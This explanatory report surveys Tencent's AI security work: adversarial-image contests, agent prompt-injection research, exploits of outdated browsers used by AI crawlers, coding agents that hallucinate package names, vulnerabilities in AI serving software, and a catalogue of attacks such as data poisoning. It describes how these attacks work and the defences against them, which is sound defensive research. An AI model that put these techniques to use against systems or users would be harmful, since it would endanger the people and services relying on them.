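Their entry labelled 50.6% of the pictures correctly against all 48 attacks. The runner-up, from Tsinghua University, scored 40.8%. Every other team scored below 10%, many of them below 1%.

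A year later, Xie and colleagues applied the new scoring to the defence that won the 2017 contest. Against only the five best attacks from 2017, it labelled 0.04% of the pictures correctly. Part of that low score comes from the looser pixel limit, since the defence was designed for changes of up to 16 and now faced changes of up to 32. Even so, winning the contest had not shown that the defence could withstand a stricter test.

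The best argument for such contests is that researchers who test their own defence choose the attacks, and may unintentionally choose ones it can handle. At CAAD, the attacks came from 48 rival programs whose developers were competing for prize money.

The leaderboard score, however, did not count a defence's mistakes on ordinary photographs. One of Xie and colleagues' networks with the averaging blocks correctly labelled 79.08% of unaltered pictures after normal training, but only 65.30% after adversarial training. A company that expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the normally trained version.

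### A famous face on stage

According to KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018), GeekPwn also held CAAD as a live event, first in Las Vegas during the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2018, where six teams competed. Under the announced format, each team received a picture it had not seen before and had to alter it so that a rival's classifier would mistake it for an object the judges had picked.

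At the Shanghai final that October, Yuxin Wu and Cihang Xie, two of the researchers behind the winning defence, also attacked Amazon's celebrity recognition service. They altered a picture of the host, Jiang Changjian, and the service identified him as Arnold Schwarzenegger. GeekPwn says this attack won them the live championship.

The demonstration showed that the service could confuse two very different faces. GeekPwn does not say how many pictures or attempts the team needed, whether the same method worked on other people, or how much it changed the picture. These details would matter to anyone who relies on face recognition at a door or an airport, but one clear success is enough for a contest judge, and an audience can understand it without statistics.

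### From image classifiers to live chatbots

The later GEEKCON contests on record returned to more conventional targets. CTFtime, a calendar of hacking competitions, lists one on Android security in August 2023 and one on phones and vehicles in April 2024. The organisers compared the format to a crash test, with contestants attacking systems under realistic conditions.

Public authorities also began running AI contests. In September 2025 the internet regulators and education departments of Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and Inner Mongolia held one during China's national cybersecurity week. Cao (2025) reported that it tested contestants on adversarial examples, like the image attacks at CAAD, and also on detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) and the data security of large models.

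A public test in 2025 went further, because its targets were language-model products already in use. Chinese authorities and companies ran it together, and it reportedly found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them (63%) specific to language models. The other 104 were presumably flaws that any online service might have, such as faulty access checks, and the older skills of Tencent's labs would apply directly to those.

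The totals do not show whether a Tencent product was tested. Even if one was, they would be hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into finding the flaws. Ten flaws in a chatbot might be a good result if hundreds of skilled people attacked it for a week, but would be alarming if one person found them in an afternoon. Unless the organisers publish how serious each flaw was, readers also cannot tell whether a total consists of leaked user conversations or rude answers.

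A count of successful attacks is more informative when the organisers also publish the number of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a large public competition made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. Dividing the number of successful attacks by that total gives the attack success rate. The rate still depends on who took part and how hard they tried, since a thousand copies of one weak attack would lower it without making any agent safer.

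The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has tested models since 2024, including their resistance to prompt injection. Repeated testing by one institution makes results easier to compare over time. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, quotes a CAICT finding that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher under "inducement attacks", which try to coax a model into misbehaving. The rate therefore tripled, but it could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. The quoted finding does not name the model.

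Some dangers are hard to measure with a contest or a count of flaws. Judges can confirm within seconds that a classifier has mistaken a television host for a film star. But to find out whether a model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, experts must assess long answers and compare them with what the person could have found without the model. Prizes for breaking a system quickly attract few people to that work, and publishing a successful entry could be dangerous.

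## How did Xuanwu Lab come to study language models?

Xuanwu Lab said in January 2024 that it had begun studying how AI could help with security work before ChatGPT came out, and had moved further into large language models afterwards. It did not say what the earlier work was. Outsiders knew the lab mainly for finding flaws in ordinary devices and software, and much of its AI research uses a method it had already used in that work.

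### Faults where two systems meet

BadPower, the attack on fast chargers, is a good example of the method. Older USB chargers supply 5 volts, while fast chargers can supply up to 20. The charger and the phone have to agree on a voltage, so the cable carries data as well as power. According to a Taiwanese report, *騰訊安全玄武實驗室發現安全問題「BadPower」,透過快充對設備進行物理攻擊*, some makers let the charger's built-in software be rewritten over that data connection without properly checking who was rewriting it. An attacker could make the charger send 20 volts to a device that can take only 5.

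SC Magazine reported that Xuanwu tested 35 of about 234 fast-charging products and found the problem in at least 18, from eight brands. An attacker could reach 11 of the 18 through an ordinary device such as a phone or laptop. If the lab picked products it already suspected, the share across the whole market would be lower. Some affected chargers cannot be repaired because of the chips they use, according to The Independent's *BadPower attack can trick devices into setting themselves on fire* (2020).

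The makers wrongly assumed that anything plugged into a charger would only draw power. In June 2020 the lab found a similar fault in how two pieces of web software worked together. Apache Shiro checks users' logins, and Spring directs their requests to the right part of a program. When a site used both, a specially written request could get past the login check, most likely because the two programs read it differently.

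Some of the lab's finds don't fit this pattern. In 2019 it traced a flaw in Adobe's PDF reader to an incomplete repair Adobe had made six years earlier, a mistake within one company's program. But a language model connects to far more things than a charger does, including web pages, files and libraries of other people's code, so the lab's experience of looking for faults in connections was good preparation.

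### Hiding names from the model's provider

When somebody pastes a contract into an online chatbot, the company that runs the model can read it. People could already strip the names out before sending a text, but then the answer came back without them too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Hide and Seek (HaS)*, proposed a way to hide private details and put them back afterwards:

1. A program on the user's own phone or computer finds names, places, dates, sums of money and similar details, and replaces them.
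2. The altered text goes to the online model, which might translate it, for example.
3. A small language model on the user's device compares the original text, the altered text and the translation, and writes out the translation with the real details restored.

The researchers tried two ways of hiding details in a text. Their example is a news item about the FBI investigating a cyberattack that took place on 10 August 2023 at a company's headquarters in Washington. In one version, a small model invented replacements, so the FBI became the CIA, the date became 15 September 2025 and Washington became New York. In the other, existing name-recognition software replaced each detail with a category label, such as "ORG" for an organisation.

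For the small models, they used two versions of BLOOMZ, an openly available model family, with 560 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained these models on news articles that OpenAI's GPT models had altered and restored.

To test the protection, the researchers played the part of a provider or eavesdropper who had obtained the altered texts. They trained another model on 30,000 further articles to reconstruct the originals, and scored each result:

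protection = 1 − similarity between the original and the reconstruction

A score of 0 means that the attacker recovered the text word for word. They also checked how much the hiding interfered with two ordinary tasks, sorting 1,490 BBC articles by topic and translating text, which they scored against output from the translation service DeepL. The table gives the results with the larger model, and higher is better in every column.

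| Method | Protection | Sorting by topic (F1) | Translation (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | – | 91.20 | 61.95 |
| Invented replacements | 0.326 | 90.98 | 60.52 |
| Category labels | 0.407 | 90.14 | 61.43 |

Labels protected the text better, probably because an invented replacement often resembles the original. A reader who sees "CIA" in a story about a cyberattack might well guess that the original was "FBI", and the researchers planned to make such near-synonyms rarer. Labels did slightly worse at sorting but better at translation, because they were easier for the restoring model to replace correctly. Giving the attacker the lab's own trained models as a starting point made little difference.

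The protection score is hard to interpret, however, because it compares whole texts, including words that nobody tried to hide. Even an attacker who recovered no names would produce something fairly similar to the original. Chen and colleagues give neither a score for such an attacker nor the number of names recovered. Their scores can be used to rank the two methods but don't measure how likely a provider is to learn users' names.

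HaS also leaves verbs and sentence structure unchanged, so a reader could still tell that a letter about a secret merger concerned a merger. The method fails too when the answer depends on the hidden detail. If a user asks when a company was founded, the online model will answer about the invented company. The paper's list of 14 kinds of detail omits phone numbers and passwords, which many people would most want to hide.

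The lab continued the project and in December 2023 released *HaS-820m*, a model for Chinese and English. A later version, which a model-hosting company describes in *HaS Text Model*, labels each hidden item with a number as well as a category. "CloudGenius Inc." and "CloudGenius" then get the same label, while a second company in the same contract would get a different one. With the category-only labels of 2023, the online model could not have told two companies apart.

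### Sorting alarms

In January 2024 the lab described a robot that uses a language model to help defenders. Companies install software that raises an alert whenever activity on their computers matches a rule, such as a program behaving like known malware. The rules produce many false alarms, and working out which alerts are real takes experts, who are expensive and cannot keep up when alerts suddenly increase. The robot investigates each alert and collects evidence. Companies can run it on their own machines, which suits those unwilling to upload data about attacks on their networks.

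In its summary, the lab claims expert analysis and high throughput but gives no figures. The most important figure would be how often the robot dismisses a real attack. If 10 of 10,000 alerts are real, a robot that dismisses all of them is right 99.9% of the time but misses every attack.

Like HaS, the robot can keep sensitive data away from outside providers. In March 2025 the lab also ran a full-size DeepSeek model, with 671 billion parameters, on a computer that had no graphics processors and cost about 38,000 yuan. It produced at most 7.17 tokens (word fragments) a second, which is enough for one person's conversation but far too slow to process thousands of alerts.

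Xuanwu also studied attacks on the models' users. In August 2025 its researchers presented work at Black Hat on prompt injections that let an attacker take over an AI agent and run code on the user's computer.

### A browser inside the data centre

Chatbots that search the web often open pages in an ordinary browser running on the chatbot company's servers. Guancheng Li and Zheng Wang explain why this is risky in Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper*, published on 2 February 2026. A browser is a very complex program that runs code from whatever page it opens. On a home computer, the danger is limited by frequent automatic updates and a sandbox that keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the machine.

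Servers often lack both protections. Some companies delay updates because a new version might display pages differently. Others switch the sandbox off because it will not start inside a container, the sealed unit in which companies commonly run server programs. A hijacked browser also does more harm on a server than at home, where it mainly harms one person. A server's browser may work for many users and several products at once, and may share a network with the company's databases. Attackers could also alter pages before they reach the model, and so change its answers.

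Li and Wang tested several AI products and describe four cases. In three, they took control of the server. In the fourth, the sandbox appeared to be on, and they reached only an internal service that holds information about the cloud system. Because the browsers were old, they could use flaws that were already public. The three versions they identify were Chrome 120, 121 and 122, while the latest stable version in their speed tests was 143.

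Some of the products had protections, such as a list of approved websites, but the researchers got around them. In one case the weak point was a background crawler that users could not see and the product's documentation did not mention. A security team can easily forget to update the browser such a crawler uses.

The affected products together serve more than a billion people, all of them possible victims, but nobody has reported that criminals used these flaws. The researchers do not name the products, so it is unclear whether any were Tencent's own.

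Li and Wang's defence has two parts. The first is to switch off whatever the browser does not need, which they call reducing the attack surface. A browser that only takes screenshots has no use for video calls or plug-ins. They calculate that graphics features accounted for about 16% of Chrome's high-severity flaws between 2023 and 2025, and the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, for about 23%. Turning off both would remove nearly 40% of such flaws. They list turning off the compiler as optional because it slows pages down, but a company that skips that step would remove only about 16%.

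The second part limits what attackers can do when they get in anyway. Companies should put the browser on a separate network, make its files read-only and, ideally, start a fresh copy for each task. Li and Wang also released SEChrome, a free program that checks the browser's requests to the operating system and blocks any attempt to open a file or start a program not on an approved list.

SEChrome can work in two ways. One slowed the browser by less than 2% in three standard speed tests but requires special permissions that some cloud services do not grant. The other runs almost anywhere but slowed the browser by 11% to 33%.

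The researchers report that their defence stopped every attack they tried on older versions of Chrome. Of the five flaws they list, one had no effect because they had switched off the feature that contained it, and SEChrome blocked the other four when the attack tried to access a forbidden file or command. The researchers chose these flaws themselves from ones already known, and Li and Wang report no attacks by rival teams like those at CAAD.

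Neither part of Li and Wang's defence would stop a prompt injection, which they also mention, because even a perfectly secure browser would pass the hidden instructions to the model with the rest of the page. The defence protects the server from the web, but the model still has to distinguish the trustworthy parts of a page from the untrustworthy ones.

### Packages that do not exist

HaS, the Black Hat talk and the white paper all deal with hostile people who read, attack or hide instructions. On 28 February 2026 the lab published a study that starts with the model's own poor decisions. Tianchu Chen (2026) studied coding agents, which write whole programs from a short request such as "Build a Django website" (Django is a popular website toolkit).

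Programmers build most software partly from packages, pieces of ready-made code that they download from public libraries. Someone who asks an agent for a website usually doesn't say which packages to use, so the agent chooses the packages and their versions and installs them, often without the user checking. Chen found that some agents pick outdated versions, because those appear most often in the text the model learned from. They also make up names of packages that don't exist. Chen calls both kinds of bad choice "ghost dependencies", a dependency being a package that a program needs.

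Chen tested "mainstream" coding tools and leading models but names none of them, and gives figures for only one, "Model A". Model A scored close to the best models in mathematics, coding and tool use, and was among the five most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. When Chen asked it for Python websites, it almost always chose versions from 2023 or earlier. For more unusual requests, such as a package to improve a site's visual effects, it invented package names up to 40% of the time, the highest rate in the tests. Chen does not give an average or the number of attempts, and the rate for ordinary requests was probably lower.

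An old version isn't necessarily dangerous, but when Chen had a coding agent build and launch a complete web application, it included an outdated component with a serious, publicly known flaw through which an outsider could steal data from the database. No attacker had influenced the agent, so this result is closer to AI safety, although the lab's blog tags the post "ai security".

An attacker can register a package name that a model has invented and put malicious code behind it. Criminals have long done something similar with names that people mistype. A model's mistakes are easier to predict because it tends to repeat them, and an agent may install the package before anyone notices the odd name.

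To see whether this happens in practice, Chen registered a package in a public library under a name that Model A often invented, with no runnable code. In 20 days the package received more than 500 downloads, nearly a thousandth as many as the real package it resembled. Chen then deleted every version but kept the name so that nobody else could register it.

Fewer than five hundred agents may have made the same mistake, because the download count can include downloads by people and by programs that scan new packages for malware, and one project may download a package many times. Chen excluded copies that mirror servers had made, and the total was well above that of other unused packages, so scanning alone probably doesn't explain it.

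Companies usually check packages after programmers finish a piece of code and before they release it, which is too late if a coding agent has already installed a malicious package. Xuanwu offers a free plug-in for CodeBuddy Code, Tencent Cloud's coding agent, that checks packages just before the agent lists or installs them. The plug-in draws on Atuin, the lab's large catalogue of software. It can allow a safe choice, replace a risky version or an invented name without asking, tell the agent to try again, or block the installation and raise an alarm. In one demonstration, a user mistyped a package name as "aihottp", and the plug-in stopped the agent from installing a malicious package with that name.

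Chen gives two demonstrations but does not say how often the plug-in catches a bad package or blocks a good one. The plug-in replaces packages without asking, so if a newer version breaks a program written for the old one, the user may not know why. When the model has invented a name, the plug-in has to work out which real package should replace it, which may be hard for names it has not seen before.

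The lab also plans to use HaS with coding agents, which often upload large parts of a project to an online model, including passwords and access keys left in the code. Another planned feature would give the agent current documentation for each package it uses. This would address the cause of many bad choices more directly than checking them afterwards, because the model would rely less on what was common when it was trained.

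## What flaws have Tencent's teams found in the software that AI runs on?

Ghost dependencies are dangerous because a coding agent runs whatever it downloads. Much AI infrastructure, the software developers use to train models, serve them to users and connect them to tools, has similar weaknesses. Tencent's teams have reported flaws in this software since 2017, first in TensorFlow and more recently in programs that run language models and agents.

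### Why AI software is exposed

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but the file that stores it can also contain harmful code. Developers write most AI programs in Python, and Python's own format for saving objects, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can also start other programs, so anyone who loads a stranger's model in this format may run the stranger's code without noticing.

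The developers of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, had trouble fixing a flaw that let a malicious model run code on the server when it was loaded, according to advisories collected by Vulners, a vulnerability search service. They turned on a setting in PyTorch, the AI library that vLLM uses, to limit what a model file could do, but the setting did not stop the attack in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. A company that had updated vLLM but kept an older PyTorch was still vulnerable, much as Apache Shiro and Spring were unsafe only in combination.

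Tencent's own models had the same weakness. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from outside researchers and passes them to the makers, published *Tencent HunyuanVideo load_vae Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) on 1 December. The flaw was in deserialization, the step that turns a saved file back into objects, and an attacker who persuaded someone to open a malicious file could run code with full control of the machine. On the same day it published a similar flaw in HunyuanDiT, Tencent's image generator, and a further notice covers another part of that program. Tencent issued updates for all three. It is unclear whether any of Tencent's security labs had examined this code before release, but in the same year Zhuque was reporting ways to run code on other developers' AI software.

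A large language model often runs on several servers that constantly send each other messages. Developers tend to assume that only their own machines can reach these channels, so they leave out logins and safety checks. This is reasonable unless somebody connects a server to the internet. BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution* summarises research by the security company Oligo Security, which found programs that unpickled messages arriving over the network. Oligo traced the unsafe code to Meta's Llama software. Developers had copied it from project to project, and it ended up in programs from Nvidia and Microsoft as well as in vLLM and SGLang, another program for serving models.

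Copied code takes a long time to replace. In a note for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, Cullen wrote that SGLang still used pickle for these messages by default, although its developers were moving to a safer format. He advised operators to turn it off and restrict access to the network.

Some programs have no login. Tencent Technical Engineering's *Detecting Critical AI Infrastructure Vulnerabilities with AI-Infra-Guard* gives the example of Ollama, which lets people run language models on their own machines. Its official container package reportedly opens Ollama to the network without a password, so a visitor could delete models, copy private ones or use the owner's graphics processors for free.

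Some workflow tools and agents directly run what a model writes, so anyone who can influence the model can also influence the machine.

### Blade Team and TensorFlow

Blade found its first flaws in TensorFlow while reviewing the published code. In December 2017, Tencent announced a "significant security loophole" that exposed programmers to "huge risks", according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Finds Vulnerabilities in Google's AI System* (2017). Tencent claimed that ordinary hackers could take control of a user's AI program at low cost.

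In 2020, TensorFlow's own list of security advisories credited Blade with seven of its ten entries: one early report without a number and all six numbered advisories of 2018. Baidu's security lab reported another, and Google's developers found the remaining two.

Public databases rate flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3 of the system, the usual score is a sum rounded up to the next tenth:

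score = impact + ease of attack

The impact score is 5.87 if an attacker could read all the data, change it and stop the system, but 3.60 if they could do only one of these. For a simple network attack that needs no login, the ease-of-attack score is 3.89 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 2.84 if the victim has to do something, such as open a file.

| Where the flaw was | Identifier | Affected versions | Severity |
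|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, which store a partly or fully trained model | CVE-2018-7575 | 1.0.0 to before 1.7.1 | 9.8 |
| TOCO, a tool that converts models for phones and other small devices | CVE-2018-8825 | 1.5.0 to before 1.7.1 | 8.8 |
| Configuration files | CVE-2018-10055 | before 1.7.1 | High |
| BMP images | CVE-2018-21233 | before 1.7.0 | 6.5 |

The figures come from Ecosyste.ms for checkpoints and, in *Out-of-bounds read in TensorFlow*, for images; from the security company Corgea for TOCO; and from the open-source vulnerability database OSV for configuration files. Blade's other three entries were another out-of-bounds read, an error in reading GIF images that would normally crash the program, and a fault caused by using an old version of Snappy, a compression library.

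The checkpoint and image flaws came from almost the same mistake. In both, a very large number in a file made TensorFlow miscalculate a memory position and read past the end of the file's contents, which could reveal other data the program had in memory, such as another user's. The image flaw received a severity score of 6.5 and the checkpoint flaw 9.8, because whoever scored the checkpoint flaw assumed that an attacker could take total control without the victim doing anything. But its published description mentions only reading memory, and somebody has to load the malicious checkpoint. Scored on the same assumptions as the image flaw, it would also get 6.5.

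The image flaw may even have been easier to exploit, because a website that labels users' photographs has to open files from strangers, while a company can usually choose whose trained models it loads. Ecosyste.ms also lists an estimate, from a separate system, that there is about a 0.12% chance of attackers using the checkpoint flaw in the next 30 days.

The TOCO flaw comes closest to what Tencent warned about in 2017. According to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2018-8825 tensorflow* (2019), a malformed model could crash the converter or overflow its memory, potentially letting an attacker run code. Tencent's description was too broad for the other flaws, most of which could make TensorFlow crash or reveal the contents of memory.

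Google's developers fixed all four flaws in the table by TensorFlow 1.7.1 and publicly credited Blade. They also urged users to read TensorFlow's security model, which explains what the software protects against and what it leaves to users. Tesla did less about the lane stickers, but Google had the easier job of fixing ordinary code.

### Zhuque's and Xuanwu's finds

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Security Advisories* lists 74 flaws in 23 products, and many of them concern the Linux operating system, not AI. The table below covers the lab's main AI entries and Xuanwu's flaw in ComfyUI-Manager. Each flaw is dated by its first public notice, which may not be the day the fix came out.

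| Cause | Software | Identifier | Severity | Affected versions | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs input as code | Langflow, for building agents | CVE-2026-33873 | 9.9 | up to 1.8.1 | 24 March 2026 |
| Runs input as code | NVIDIA NeMo, for building language models | CVE-2025-23312 | High | before 2.4.0 | 29 August 2025 |
| Unsafe reading of settings | NVIDIA Isaac Lab, for training robots in simulation | CVE-2025-23356 | High | before 2.2.1 | 13 October 2025 |
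| Fetches what it should not | vLLM | CVE-2025-6242 | High | 0.5.0 to before 0.11.0 | 7 October 2025 |
| Fetches what it should not | LLaMA-Factory, for adapting existing models | CVE-2025-61784 | High | up to 0.9.3 | 7 October 2025 |
| Fetches what it should not | Flowise, for building agents | CVE-2026-69257 | High | up to 3.1.2 | 4 August 2026 |
| Weak access control | ComfyUI-Manager | CVE-2025-67303 | 7.5 | before 3.38 | 5 January 2026 |
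| Weak access control | Open WebUI, a chat interface | CVE-2026-45386 | Medium | before 0.9.5 | 11 May 2026 |
| Alters pictures for the model | vLLM | CVE-2026-12491 | Medium | 0.11.0 to 0.23.0 | 17 June 2026 |

The developers of Langflow and ComfyUI-Manager publicly credit the Tencent researchers, and NVIDIA publicly credits both a Zhuque researcher and an outsider for NeMo. For the vLLM, LLaMA-Factory, Flowise and Open WebUI entries, the credit comes from Zhuque's own list, which gives severity as "high" or "medium" without scores.

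The three fetching flaws are examples of server-side request forgery. Many AI services accept a web address, such as a link to a picture the user wants described, and download the file themselves. If the service doesn't check the address, a user can enter one inside the company's private network and reach a system that outsiders can't contact directly. LLaMA-Factory also had a flaw that could expose files on the server itself. Flowise blocked internal addresses, but according to Tencent Zhuque Lab, an attacker could get past the block by writing them in a different notation.

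The second flaw Zhuque found in vLLM is unusual because exploiting it doesn't require breaking into anything. A photo file can include an instruction to rotate the picture before displaying it, and a PNG can mark some colours as transparent. vLLM did not handle these consistently, so the model could receive a different picture from the one a person saw. Someone might use this to get a forbidden image past a model that checks uploads. The effect resembles that of an adversarial example, but the cause is an ordinary programming mistake.

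Agents are also hard to secure because they need tools to be useful. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, had a list of tools approved as safe for its agents to use. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* describes how one approved tool could still reveal the server's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. OpenClaw's developers had blocked one way of reading them but overlooked another. The lab reports that it used an automated system to find 18 flaws in OpenClaw, ten of them high-risk, and that the developers acknowledged and fixed them all.

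In the same article, Zhuque says it has helped communities including Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, fix serious flaws. It gives no identifier for any Hugging Face flaw, so outsiders cannot easily check this claim.

NVIDIA publicly credits Zhuque with nine numbered flaws and Xuanwu with at least three. Besides the shared NeMo credit, Zhuque shares one credit with an outside researcher. Xuanwu shares one with Atuin, the lab's automated flaw-finding system. NVIDIA also credits Blade for flaws numbered in 2021. NVIDIA's page does not name the affected products, and the company also makes graphics drivers for games, so these totals can't be taken as counts of AI flaws.

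NVIDIA credits three flaws to Yunding Lab, another Tencent team, and six to "TencentAISec". A longer version of Tencent's credit table, with entries from 2025, lists one of these six as a flaw in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training very large language models, and credits it to "Wukong, Tencent". It also credits that name with flaws in LLaMA-Factory and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Names like these may belong to one of the four labs or to a separate team, so counting credits by lab probably misses some of Tencent's work.

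### A disagreement about ComfyUI-Manager

Tencent's Xuanwu Lab claims in *Arbitrary File Upload Leading to RCE in ComfyUI-Manager* (2026) that the flaw allowed a full takeover of a server "in out-of-the-box configurations". But the developers' advisory, which appears in OSV's *ComfyUI-Manager has an Unprotected Alternate Channel (CWE-420)*, lists ordinary installations as "not affected", because by default ComfyUI accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The danger arises when an owner opens it to other machines, for example to use a powerful office computer from home.

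The developers seem right on this point, since an attacker must be able to reach a program to attack it. Xuanwu may have meant that a server already open to the network was vulnerable without further changes. The lab's advice to limit network access fits that reading.

ComfyUI-Manager kept its settings in a folder that strangers could change through ComfyUI's web interface. One setting controlled how strict the program's security was. An attacker could lower it and then do things the stricter level would have blocked, such as adding a malicious source of extensions.

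The developers moved the settings to a protected folder and raised any security level below "normal". ComfyUI itself provides the protection, so if a user updates only ComfyUI-Manager, the new version of the manager switches to the strictest level and blocks new installations. Old settings stay in a backup folder, and the manager reminds the user about the folder until they delete it.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67303* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a score of 7.5. OSV's rating shows that this counts only the ability to change data, with 3.60 for impact and 3.89 for exploitability. The score would be 9.8 if it counted the full takeover that Xuanwu describes, but it leaves out what an attacker might do next with the changed settings.

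### When checking code means running it

CVE-2026-33873, a flaw in Langflow, is the clearest example of a reasonable precaution failing. People use Langflow to build AI agents and workflows from ready-made components. If they need a new component, they can describe it to Langflow's Agentic Assistant, and a language model writes the Python code. Langflow checks the code before passing it on.

Langflow's check on new components built each one, because some mistakes, such as giving an input and an output the same name, are hard to catch by reading code. But building a component in Python means running its code. Langflow did this on its own server before the check had decided whether the code was acceptable, with no barrier between the new code and everything else Langflow could reach.

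The developers had assumed that a safety check must itself be safe. They also trusted the model's code more than they would probably have trusted a file from an unknown user, although the assistant writes whatever its users ask for. An attacker who could use the assistant and influence its answer could read files, steal passwords or take over the Langflow program. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would have helped only a little, because attackers can jailbreak models and harmful code often looks ordinary.

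The developers credit a Zhuque researcher and call the flaw critical in their advisory, which appears in CERT-Renater's *Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* (2026). They say someone running Langflow alone on a laptop could mostly harm only themselves, while on a shared server one user could attack the others.

The attacker needs an account, but Langflow's default settings automatically log in every visitor with the highest level of access. The developers warn that this setting is only for development. If a server's owner had left it on and opened Langflow to the internet, the account requirement would not have stopped an attacker.

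The rating in *CVE-2026-33873*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), assumes that the attacker has an ordinary account. The security company Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873* gives the resulting score as 9.9, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33873* (2026) lists 9.3 under the newer CVSS 4.0. Neither score accounts for how an owner has set up Langflow, so both are too high for the laptop and about right for the shared server.

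Version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw. The advisory recommends that the check read the code without running it. If a product has to run code from a model, it should ask a person to approve the code first and then run it in a sandbox separate from the main server. The sandbox is more reliable than the approval step because people quickly get used to clicking "approve".

### How many servers can strangers reach?

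The danger from many of these flaws depends on how many servers are open to the internet, and there is little public data on this. BeyondMachines mentions "many exposed systems" among those affected by the copied messaging code but gives no number. An October 2026 search of the advisories, credit lists and vulnerability databases behind the flaws above found no independent count of reachable servers. Those sources record versions and fixes, and developers usually don't know where people have installed their software.

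Download figures are a poor guide to how many machines running the software can be reached from outside. Ecosyste.ms lists 613,946 downloads of TensorFlow in a single month, but a downloaded copy may run on a machine that never accepts outside connections.

A useful scan would also have to separate servers that merely respond from those an attacker could take over. Suppose a scan found 1,000 Langflow servers online, 300 of them running a version older than 1.9.0, and 100 of those 300 still logging visitors in automatically. Reporting 1,000 vulnerable servers would exaggerate the problem, while reporting 100 would leave out the other 200 outdated servers, which anyone with an account could still attack. The scan would also miss servers inside company networks, some of which an attacker might reach through a fetching flaw like the one in vLLM.

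## What do Tencent's reports say about the risks of large models?

Attackers might exploit a flaw in Langflow or an open server. A company that builds language models also has to consider what a model might do when nobody is attacking the system, such as helping a user make a weapon or misleading its testers. Tencent has published much more about attackers than about the model's own behaviour, starting with a catalogue of attacks from about two years before ChatGPT.

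### A catalogue of attacks

Zhuque's AI Threat Matrix follows the format of ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. It is published on the code-sharing site GitHub as Wu, Fan and colleagues' *AISecMatrix* (about 2020). Zhuque lists the matrix among its own work, but only six of the twelve authors came from the lab. The other six came from Tencent AI Lab, which the company founded in 2016.

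The matrix has 21 entries in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a model. The groups cover the software and hardware the model depends on, data, training, deployment, everyday use, theft of the model's design, and the consequences of an attack. Most entries explain how an attack works and suggest a defence. For four entries, the researchers say no mature defence exists.

The entry on data poisoning is typical. An attacker slips altered examples into the training data so that the model misjudges one particular picture but otherwise works normally. According to the research it cites, an attacker who knows a model's parameters may need only one poisoned image. An attacker who doesn't know them can develop the images on several substitute models, which worked half the time when 1% of the training data was poisoned. The researchers advise developers to distrust data from unknown sources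 and screen it for unusual examples before training.

Another entry covers federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant sends a proposed change to a central server, which averages the proposals. Suppose nine honest participants propose raising one of the model's numbers by 0.1, and a malicious tenth proposes lowering it by 10. The average is (9 × 0.1 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.91, so the malicious participant has reversed the change. If the server ignores any proposed change of more than 1 in either direction, the average returns to 0.1. The matrix recommends such a limit, though an attacker can still do some damage by staying just under it.

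Some attacks need no access to the data. The researchers cite an experiment in which flipping 13 of a network's 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 70% to 0.1%, about the same as guessing at random among 1,000 categories. They note that this attack requires far more control over the system than data poisoning does.

Other entries describe ordinary hacking. In June 2020, Microsoft warned that attackers had installed cryptocurrency-mining software on computers meant for machine learning. Some users had changed a default setting to make a control panel easier to reach, which also let strangers reach it. In another example, loading a model file starts the Calculator program.

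So Tencent's researchers knew by about 2020 that loading a stranger's model file could run hidden code. Yet in December 2025, the Zero Day Initiative published flaws of this kind in HunyuanVideo and HunyuanDiT. The matrix recommends checking where a file came from, but that does little to help if a company's own programmers keep writing software that loads files unsafely. No record shows whether Hunyuan's programmers had read the matrix.

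The final group lists only two consequences of an attack, a wrong judgement by the model and leaked information. Both require an attack, so a model that worked as designed but gave a user instructions for a dangerous chemical would not fit anywhere in the matrix. This gap was understandable in 2020, when most commercial AI recognised faces, speech or objects. But Tencent Zhuque Lab still describes the matrix as "comprehensively mapping" the threats to AI systems, and the version on GitHub has no entry on large language models.

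### Was it the world's first?

Zhuque also calls the matrix the "world's first systematic AI security threat framework". Tencent Tech's *What’s Inside Tencent’s AI Security Attack Matrix*, a summary of the launch announcement, makes the slightly narrower claim that it was the industry's first. The obvious other candidate for first is the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE developed with Microsoft and 11 other organisations. Both matrices take their structure from ATT&CK.

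The project files for the rival *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) include a draft from 29 September 2020. The matrix launched publicly on 22 October with Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020).

Tencent's date is less certain. The latest work that *AISecMatrix* cites is from August 2020, which suggests that the researchers finished it that autumn. If they published before 22 October, Tencent was first, but by twelve weeks at most. The draft shows that the other team was already well advanced. Zhuque's claim is therefore plausible if "framework" means a published matrix in the style of ATT&CK, but doubtful if it means any catalogue of attacks on AI. Tencent's researchers cite a survey from July 2020 that sorted defences against backdoors into six types.

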